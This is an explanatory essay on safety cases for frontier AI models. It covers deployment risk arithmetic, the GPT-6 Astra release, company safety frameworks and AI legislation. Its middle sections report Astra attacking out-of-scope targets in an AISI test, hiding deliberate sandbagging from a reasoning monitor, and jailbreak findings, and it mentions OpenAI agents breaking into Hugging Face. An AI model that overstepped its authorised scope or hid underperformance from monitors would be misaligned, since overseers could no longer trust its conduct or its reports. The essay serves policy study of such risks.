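All the numbers in this example are invented. A model scores 80 per cent on a test of some dangerous skill, above the capability threshold of 50 per cent. Each year 100 people attempt the harm, and each successful attempt costs $100 million. The developer will accept no more than $40 million a year in added expected harm. The developer's safeguards double the time any piece of work takes.

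| Person gives up after | People per year | Success with no model | Success with unprotected model | Success with protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 80 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 60 days | 15 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 120 days | 5 | 1% | 20% | 5% |

Without the model, the expected number of successes is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 a year. With the unprotected model it is 0.80 + 0.75 + 1.00 = 2.55, and with the protected model 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40. The developer considers three ways of releasing the model:

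| Deployment | Assumption about access | Added successes per year | Added expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | 1 attacker in 50 gets through the vetting and uses the model unprotected | 0.05 | $5 million |
| Public interface | Every attacker can use the protected model | 0.35 | $35 million |
| Released weights | Every attacker can run the model unprotected | 2.50 | $250 million |

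All three rows have the same unprotected model and the same capability score. Under its limit, the developer could offer vetted access or a public interface but could not release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

The result for the public interface depends heavily on a guess about how long people persist. If 10 people rather than 5 persist for 120 days, and 75 rather than 80 give up after 30 days, the added harm rises from $35 million to $55 million. The developer would then have to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access, although no test result had changed. The result for vetted access depends just as heavily on a guess about how many attackers get through the vetting. If 1 in 5 did, vetted access would add $50 million of harm a year, more than the public interface adds in the original table.

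### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with its advanced cyber functions restricted.

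The capability tests made an inability argument hard to sustain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes trials in which company experts monitored the model for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and turn them into a working attack. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

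Some results were less clear. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test based on known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of them in training. It therefore built a test from more recent flaws, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra's average success at evasion was 52 per cent, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI took the more cautious view of this evidence and placed Astra at Critical.

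OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Astra could cause severe harm if people misused it or if it took harmful actions that nobody had requested, and OpenAI considered both. Clymer and colleagues' example covers only misuse by novices. A complete case for Astra would also have to consider well-resourced attackers, whom OpenAI includes in its analysis, and would need a separate branch for the model's own actions.

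The best evidence on misuse comes from red-teaming. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside organisations found no jailbreak severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build attacks, and put fixes in place. The company accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

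These results cover only the attacks that testers tried. To release the model, OpenAI also had to assume that other attackers would not find a better one, or that it would notice and respond in time if they did. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe has a month to respond, but Astra built its browser attack in less than two days. OpenAI has a response team on duty at all hours and systems that block dangerous answers as the model produces them. It has to judge whether these are fast enough for future attacks, because a refusal rate on past attacks does not show that.

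What Astra will do depends heavily on the user's level of access. OpenAI offers vetted users a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When asked to demonstrate attacks on known weaknesses, the model completed 2.4 per cent of tasks under the standard safeguards and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such demonstrations to learn which weaknesses matter, but attackers could use them too. The decision therefore depends on keeping attackers out of the programme. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it considered, requires individual members to turn on extra account security, and at first limited the most advanced work to a small group of testers.

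OpenAI tested Astra's own actions by giving it very hard cyber exercises alongside an easier target that it was not authorised to attack. Astra never went after the forbidden target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 per cent of the tests. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in use and can stop a conversation that looks dangerous. It warns that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or intervene only after harm has occurred. OpenAI does not use this monitoring on one of its programming interfaces, on the grounds that the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation.

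OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its public summary contains many test scores but no estimate of the remaining expected harm, so readers cannot use Clymer and colleagues' method of comparing the remaining risk with a numerical threshold. The summary leaves out details that might help attackers, and the internal version may contain a fuller argument. The public documents show that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards a great deal, but readers have to rely on the company's judgement that they are strong enough.

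### The British test with the classifiers off

Before the release, AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the scope of its task. The model worked on difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI ran the test without the cyber classifiers that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. In these attacks, the model planted harmful code in software that other people rely on.

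OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, gives a lower figure from AISI's testing of 60 in 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. The 12 and 29.2 per cent figures may reflect different versions of the test or different definitions of an attack. Whichever figure is used, clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

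AISI's test is good evidence about the model itself, apart from the classifiers. It shows that Astra's restraint in OpenAI's exercise did not extend to every setting. Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's exercise and worse in AISI's, so the circumstances need to be stated in any claim that Astra is more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. On 9 September OpenAI revised its system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

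The result also matters wherever the safety case relies on the model behaving well when other safeguards fail. If a classifier misses an attack, or someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere, the model's own behaviour may be all that prevents harm.

The Astra test does not show how often the released product would carry out such an attack. Customers use Astra with the classifiers and monitoring on, and few give it the kind of exercise that AISI designed. AISI said of a July test of other models, which also ran without classifiers, that the conditions did not reflect how developers offer frontier models to the public. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of the Astra test. The model often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and it might behave differently if it believed they were real.

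To learn what the result means for the product, a developer could run the same exercises with every safeguard on and measure how many attacks get through. If, for example, the safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 attacks, the rate in these exercises would fall from 29.2 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. That rate would still not apply to ordinary use, and the developer would have to show that the safeguards work equally well on attacks unlike those in the exercises.

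### Keeping the case current

A change after release may weaken some parts of the case and leave others intact. If the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example replaces a classifier, it has to measure *E*(*r*) again, because the red-team results apply to the old classifier. It can keep its estimate of how long a banned user needs to open a new account, since that depends on the identity checks. If it changes the identity checks, it has to redo that estimate instead.

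Changing who can use a model affects the estimates of who can misuse it and what they can get from it. For example, OpenAI plans to expand Daybreak Blue. Each expansion gives more defenders access to a version that will demonstrate attacks, but also gives attackers more accounts to steal. Red-team results for the standard version are little help in estimating that risk, so the developer needs new evidence about the vetting, such as how often people get access under false identities.

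A new model version calls for the most work. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both broken into a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted attack route (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, all successful.

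GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for Astra. Both models have a 100% success rate, but the newer one makes repeated attacks cheaper and leaves defenders less time to react. A safety case that assumed an attack would take nearly two days would need revision.

This test also ran without safeguards or a security team defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial network access than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the result should not be read as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. OpenAI responds in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that AISI tested a pre-release version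 and that the released model has tighter cyber safeguards. The developer would therefore have to update its capability estimates based on AISI's test, and find separate evidence that the tighter safeguards offset the increase in capability.

A new version can also undermine a claim that earlier evidence supported. Clymer and colleagues' case assumes that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. Part of their evidence, from 2025, is that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. In 2026 OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such underperformance reliably. Because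 Astra was following instructions, the result is evidence that it can hide underperformance, not that it has a hidden motive to do so. But a developer that reused the 2025 argument for Astra would need new support for the claim that the model behaves in tests as it will in use.

A developer can change a product without changing the model behind it. On 29 September OpenAI updated Astra's system card with an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The earlier capability results may still hold, but an agent that works continuously has more opportunities to take an action that nobody requested. The developer would have to check whether its monitoring works over long periods and whether users still notice when something goes wrong.

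The standard of safety can change too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The framework defines the Critical level and requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. If OpenAI changes that definition or requirement, the same evidence might no longer justify the same release.

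Changes outside the company can raise or lower the risk. Clymer and colleagues note that stronger defences in society reduce the damage from an attack or its chance of success, and that other parts of an attack may become easier without help from AI. The NCSC advises organisations to fix known weaknesses within hours and to take offline any old systems they cannot maintain. If a developer had evidence that many organisations had done so, it could justify lower values for *D* and for the chances of success.

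## Why a developer would choose to write one

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a safety case by name, and keeping one current takes continual work, so a developer needs its own reasons to write one. Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases would improve the company's internal decisions, leave it free to choose its methods and help it win outsiders' trust. *Safety Cases*, a later paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), adds that safety cases can support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

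### Decisions that executives can question

Executives who approve a release seldom run the tests themselves. If they receive only separate test results, they can ask whether each one is accurate, but they may not see which assumptions the release depends on. In the invented example of the three deployments, the case for a public release depended on a guess about how many attackers would keep trying. An executive who saw that guess in writing could ask where it came from, and hold back the release if nobody had a good answer.

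Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out a process of this kind for the company's risk reports, its published assessments of the risk from its models. Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with the criticism and decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, then see the same material. At least 200 employees receive the report without redactions. Critics get several chances to object, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the decision, and the chief executive is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

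Sketching the argument early, as Buhl and colleagues recommend, can also expose gaps while they are still easy to fix. If a developer discovers during training that it has no evidence for a claim, it can filter the training data or plan another test. It might have to withdraw a product if it discovers the gap after release.

A safety case remains useful after release. AISI's post on safety cases, by Buhl and colleagues, gives the example of a jailbreak that someone posts on social media. The company's response team could check whether the safety case already accounts for such a jailbreak, and use the answer to decide whether the existing safeguards are enough. Without a written case, the team would have to reconstruct the reasons for the release during the incident.

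There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, even in industries that have used them for decades. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there are few empirical studies, and that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, which is some evidence in their favor, but many of them make a living from the method.

### Freedom to change methods

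A company that promises to run a particular test has to keep running it after better tests appear, or rewrite the promise. Anthropic ran into this problem within about a year of publishing its first framework in September 2023. That version specified, for example, that testers should use 1 per cent of computing power for elicitation, and required a sixfold buffer to allow for later growth in a model's scale.

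In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, which gave staff time to improve their elicitation. In one domain, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not support confident predictions of that kind. It had also left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. Under more flexible rules, the first two would not have counted as lapses, but the third was a weakness in the testing itself.

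Anthropic then replaced the prescribed tests with a process inspired by safety case methods, which required it to make "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic explains that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Tests chosen beforehand could also miss new risks or trigger stronger safeguards too early.

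An argument is also useful to a company when tests stop giving clear answers. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required increasingly subjective judgements. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Outsiders may suspect that developers prefer arguments because making an argument is easier than passing a test, and this is one reason some critics prefer fixed thresholds.

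The wording of safety frameworks leaves developers the same freedom. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, if the remaining risk from a model is too high, the company may deploy it only after adding measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI has a good reason to be vague, because it cannot know which safeguards a future model will need. But nobody can check whether it has kept the promise until someone explains what "sufficiently" means for a particular model.

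Buhl and colleagues think safety cases are well suited to this task. A developer can use its framework to set the outcome that every model must achieve, and a safety case to explain how a particular model achieves it. To show that a model meets the "sufficiently minimize" requirement, the developer would have to state how much risk it accepts, how much remains and why the evidence supports that estimate. The public summary for GPT-6 Astra gave no such estimate.

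### Trust from customers, insurers and governments

Companies that build products on someone else's model take on its risks but cannot inspect how its developer made it. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case could reassure these companies, as well as individual users and governments. Aerospace firms and makers of self-driving cars already use safety cases this way. Some buyers require them, including the UK Ministry of Defence, which does so for all the equipment it acquires.

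A developer also gains commercially from extending what its safety case covers. If it can show that a model is safe for only a few applications, it may have to limit sales to those. Stronger evidence would let it offer the model for more purposes, which Buhl and colleagues think would also benefit society, provided the assurance is real.

Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, but they have almost none for catastrophes caused by AI. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), notes that the incidents recently disclosed by leading AI companies caused neither damage above $1 billion nor widespread deaths. A safety case would give an insurer specific assumptions to question, such as how quickly the developer can fix a jailbreak, and conditions to write into a policy. The insurer might then charge less, or offer cover that it would otherwise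 refuse. This benefit is speculative, since an insurer that distrusts the developer's estimates could ignore them.

Losing a government's confidence can be expensive. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. A company that already had a safety case might persuade officials to lift such an order sooner, because they could check the claims that worried them instead of starting from nothing. The safety case might make no difference if the officials' reasons were political.

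### The costs

Buhl and colleagues divide the costs of a safety case into two kinds. Risk management costs arise because a developer cannot argue convincingly that it has controlled a risk without doing the work to control it. A company that already manages its risks well pays little extra. Every company pays documentation costs, which come from keeping records and turning them into an explicit argument, but templates and shared industry standards can reduce these.

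Writing and reviewing a safety case take up the time of scarce staff. The people who best understand a safeguard are usually the ones building it, and explaining it takes time they could spend improving it. The company also needs reviewers who did not write the argument but know enough to find mistakes in it.

Careful review can also slow releases. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that a risk report may describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication, partly so that staff do not have to add recent developments at short notice. When outside reviewers take part, Anthropic asks them to comment within another 30 days. A company that made every release wait for these steps could lose a month or more. Anthropic avoids most of the delay by publishing risk reports every three to six months instead of with each model. As a result, some decisions go ahead before the full report that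 covers them.

A safety case also leaves a written record that could be used in court. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases after an accident to judge whether the developer had been negligent. A thorough case lists the defeaters that reviewers raised. If the developer released the model without answering one of them, and an accident then happened in the way it described, the document would show that the developer had known of the danger.

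The record can also help the company by showing that it looked for problems and dealt with those it found. A company that writes no safety case still has test reports and emails, which a court may order it to hand over. The more serious problem may be that staff who expect opposing lawyers to read their doubts have a reason to leave them out, which would make the safety case much less useful to executives.

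Whether the benefits exceed the costs depends partly on who would pay for an accident. Suppose that a safety case costs a developer $20 million in staff time and delay, and that a catastrophe would cost society $50 billion, of which the developer would have to bear $2 billion. (These numbers are invented.) Let *q* be the amount by which the safety case reduces the probability of the catastrophe. The developer gains financially if

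*q* × $2 billion > $20 million, or *q* > 1%

Society as a whole gains if

*q* × $50 billion > $20 million, or *q* > 0.04%

If the safety case reduces the probability by half a percentage point, it is well worth writing for society as a whole, but the developer loses money by writing it. Liability and insurance requirements narrow this gap by making the developer bear more of the loss, and the law can close it by making safety cases compulsory. A company may also write one because its leaders care about the harm to other people, which the calculation leaves out.

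### What Anthropic promises since February 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Until 2026, Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. If the safeguards were not ready, it would have to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that pledge. The company now keeps a public roadmap of safety goals and publishes risk reports, which include its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety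 research at the frontier.

In the current version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, developers should make "a strong argument" at each of several capability thresholds. For example, once a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard, but it does not commit to following all the recommendations on its own.

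Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own protections match theirs. Version 3.1 of its policy, published in April 2026, made it clearer that the company may also choose to pause in other circumstances.

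Reactions to the change differed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow in practice. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies respond.

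Under the old pledge, Anthropic was supposed to stop a model if it could not show adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic could report that a model poses significant risk in absolute terms and still deploy it, on the grounds that the benefits justify the risk or that other companies' models make the added risk small. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. A safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough, so Anthropic could use a risk report to justify a release that a safety case would not support.

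Outside review of the reports is mostly optional. Anthropic must arrange it only when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusion. The Trust can ask for a review at other times. Reviewing organisations must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements if they protect confidential information.

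### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI compare

Feakins and colleagues observe that safety cases have become more prominent in leading developers' policies. Of the three companies compared here, Google DeepMind adopts the term most directly. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company commits to preparing a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level", its name for a capability threshold. It releases such a model externally only after one of its own governance bodies finds the case adequate. The same version extends this review to some large-scale internal uses.

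OpenAI does not use the term "safety case" in the equivalent passage of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, although it turned towards safety cases after its security incidents in 2026. It promises to document why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and to identify foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. These conditions resemble the scope of a safety case because they specify when the developer must reconsider its reasoning. OpenAI reaches its conclusion through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence and does not commit to setting out each step from evidence to conclusion.

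OpenAI also interprets test results cautiously. It treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it could not rule that out.

| Developer | Operative words | When they apply | Who judges the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research, and a clear lead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
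| Google DeepMind | "safety case" | Before the external release of a model that has reached a critical capability level | A governance body within the company |
| OpenAI | "a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" | When OpenAI approves a covered model for deployment | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts |

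Of the promises that make the argument a condition of going ahead, Google DeepMind's covers the widest range of releases. Anthropic's provisions for outside criticism are the most detailed, but its duty to delay applies only in rare circumstances. All three companies make the final decision themselves, so outsiders have to trust each company to reject its own argument if it is weak.

### Laws that require reasons

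OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in the European Union and California, and the framework's promise of a documented justification closely follows the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most powerful models. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and explain what safety margins it has allowed, under what foreseeable conditions the justification would fail, and how it decided to proceed.

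A safety case could meet this requirement, whereas a list of test results would not. A safety case would also already contain most of what the report needs. But the Code does not specifically require one, and a company could also comply with an ordinary written explanation if it were detailed enough.

California's SB 53 requires less reasoning about each model. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. They do not have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the law does not mention safety cases.

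SB 53 gives developers a reason to be careful about what they conclude. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that declares a model safe despite its own evidence to the contrary could therefore break the law. If a company turned out to be wrong, a record of honest reasoning would help it show that it had acted in good faith.

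Illinois will require audits from 2028, and an auditor has to be able to follow what a company did and why. The state does not require a safety case by name, but a developer that keeps its tests, assumptions and decisions in one argument will probably find an audit easier than a developer that has to assemble them afterwards.

Preparing early could also give a developer influence over later rules. GovAI points out that companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted somewhat similar standards within months of Anthropic's first policy, which Anthropic counts as a success of that policy. If safety cases follow the same path, the companies that write them first will help determine what regulators consider adequate, which gives regulators a reason to develop their own standards.

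Buhl and colleagues describe a gradual approach in which regulators could at first require developers to submit safety cases without having the power to block a release. Officials would learn how to review the cases, and could seek stronger powers if they revealed serious risks. Regulators in the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries already have to approve a safety case before they license certain facilities or operators.

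### Proposals in the US Congress

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The United States had no federal AI law in force at the time. According to Baker Botts, the bill would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models.

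The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

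These rules place the burden of proof on the government, not on the developer as a safety case does. Officials would have to show a judge that the model was imminently dangerous, and if the evidence were unclear, the model would stay on the market. The industry recommendations in Anthropic's own policy go further than the draft, favouring third parties with the authority to decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate.

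The draft could weaken some of the incentives to explain a release. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and incident reports. Those categories cover much of SB 53 and would probably include the audits in Illinois. Democrats in Congress have largely resisted attempts to override state safeguards. Technology groups complain about the cost of complying with different rules in each state.

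A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, was already before the House of Representatives. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also considers the draft weaker, but finds it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers have done.

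Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft bill in response to criticism from safety advocates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 5 November, Baker Botts still described it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. The firm advises businesses that build, buy or depend on advanced AI to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their suppliers now, because it expects these subjects to shape future contracts. Customers may therefore ask developers for better explanations before Congress does.

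## The view that tests with fixed thresholds serve better

Some people who want developers to control severe risks prefer short rules to long arguments. They usually favor if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place". If the safeguard isn't ready, the developer waits. Anthropic built its first policy, in September 2023, on this principle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the policies of 12 companies. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which supply the "if", and eight state conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

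### The advantages of deciding in advance

A company that publishes a threshold before it trains a model does not know whether the threshold will hold up the model's release. By the time it writes a safety case for the finished model, it has paid for the training, customers may be waiting, and the staff who write the argument know which conclusion their employer would like. They may, perhaps without noticing, write it to fit a decision senior managers have already made.

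The invented example of the three deployments shows how easily this could happen. Changing the assumptions could not bring the model's test score below the threshold, but a public release stayed within the developer's limit on harm if 5 attackers persisted for 120 days and not if 10 did. A team that wanted to release the model could assume 5 without being obviously dishonest, and a reviewer would struggle to prove the figure wrong.

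Outsiders can also check a threshold quickly. A journalist or a rival company can compare a published score with a published limit and see whether one developer's limit is looser than another's. Checking a safety case takes specialists much longer, and they may need confidential evidence.

Thresholds are already part of the law. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use.

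### Releasing rules early and revising them

Holden Karnofsky argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that simple commitments would also improve risk management faster than demands for full justification. He wrote the article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of if-then commitments.

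He started from the problem that people understood the risks of AI poorly, so strict rules might be badly designed and obstruct progress, but waiting for better knowledge could mean tolerating serious danger. Other industries had taken decades to develop mature risk management. America's nuclear regulator can quantify the risk of a reactor accident partly because it concentrates on the limited set of events that could damage the reactor core. AI raises a much wider and vaguer range of concerns.

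Karnofsky gave the example of biological weapons. To manage the risk that AI would help someone make one, a company would ideally know which weapons a model could help make, which people it could help and by how much, how to recognise such a model, and which safeguards would stop those people. The questions concern future models, so there were no incidents to study. Karnofsky thought companies might not have well-grounded answers until dangerous models already existed.

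Karnofsky therefore proposed that companies treat their commitments as a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for a basic first version that a company releases to learn from its faults. Such commitments would often be vague and poorly justified. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they eventually resolved the open questions.

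This is a good argument against waiting for a complete safety case before doing anything. It is a weaker argument against safety cases themselves, because a developer can write a rough one early and improve it. Buhl and colleagues recommend starting before the methods mature, because writing safety cases is how the methods will improve, but they warn decision-makers not to rely on the early ones.

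### What Karnofsky learned at Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the policy that dropped the company's pledge to pause. In February 2026 he published a mixed assessment of the old thresholds.

Karnofsky considers one requirement of Anthropic's policy a partial success. Models that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons needed a tier of safeguards called ASL-3, which meant making them much harder to jailbreak on these subjects. Researchers gave priority to better classifiers largely because of the policy. Other departments then had to build the classifiers into products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partners to run the same protections. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very like its policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the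 effort. He is an insider judging his own project, but his account explains how a simple public rule could get busy departments to cooperate.

The higher thresholds worked badly. People generally understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

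This counts against the claim that commercial pressure cannot easily weaken a threshold. A company cannot change a score after the test, but its staff still have to decide whether the score, together with other evidence, means that the model has crossed the threshold. They have more reason to decide that it has not when crossing it would cost the company more.

Anthropic also found that the answer could remain unclear for a long time. In May 2025 it turned on the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He had expected capability tests to be more informative. In practice, whether the commitment's condition was met had come to depend on whether Anthropic could make a convincing argument.

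Revising the rules was also slow. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and it took a year. He had always regarded the first policy as a draft, and was frustrated that others treated it as sacred. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, one critic of Anthropic's change argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another told Karnofsky that many people saw the if-then structure as the policy's main contribution to safety. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically.

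Karnofsky and his critics both have a point, and their disagreement reveals a weakness in his 2024 proposal. Revising a rule often keeps it in line with current evidence, but outsiders trust a rule because the company can't easily change it. A company could reduce this conflict by letting staff change the tests freely but requiring outside approval to loosen the threshold.

### Rules and safety cases compared

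Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with specific rules from a regulator, such as a requirement to use a particular safety test or training technique.

| Consideration | Specific rules | Safety cases | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Regulators may not know which practices are adequate, and outdated rules are hard to change | Developers choose methods that suit the model | Safety cases |
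| Innovation | Developers have little reason to do more than the rules require | Developers can use a new method if they can defend it | Safety cases |
| Responsibility | Regulators have to identify adequate practices, with less information and expertise | Developers have to identify them | Safety cases |
| Transparency | Rules are usually public, clear and fairly short | Safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret | Rules |
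| Consistency | Regulators can check compliance objectively | Much depends on the regulator's judgement | Rules |
| Cost to developers | Compliance is often cheaper and the legal position clearer, unless badly written rules impose pointless work | Compliance often costs more | Usually rules |
| Gaming | Developers can exploit loopholes | A weak argument may pass a subjective review | Unclear |
| Capture by industry | Companies can lobby while regulators write the rules | Regulators have more room to do favours and may depend on companies for information | Unclear |
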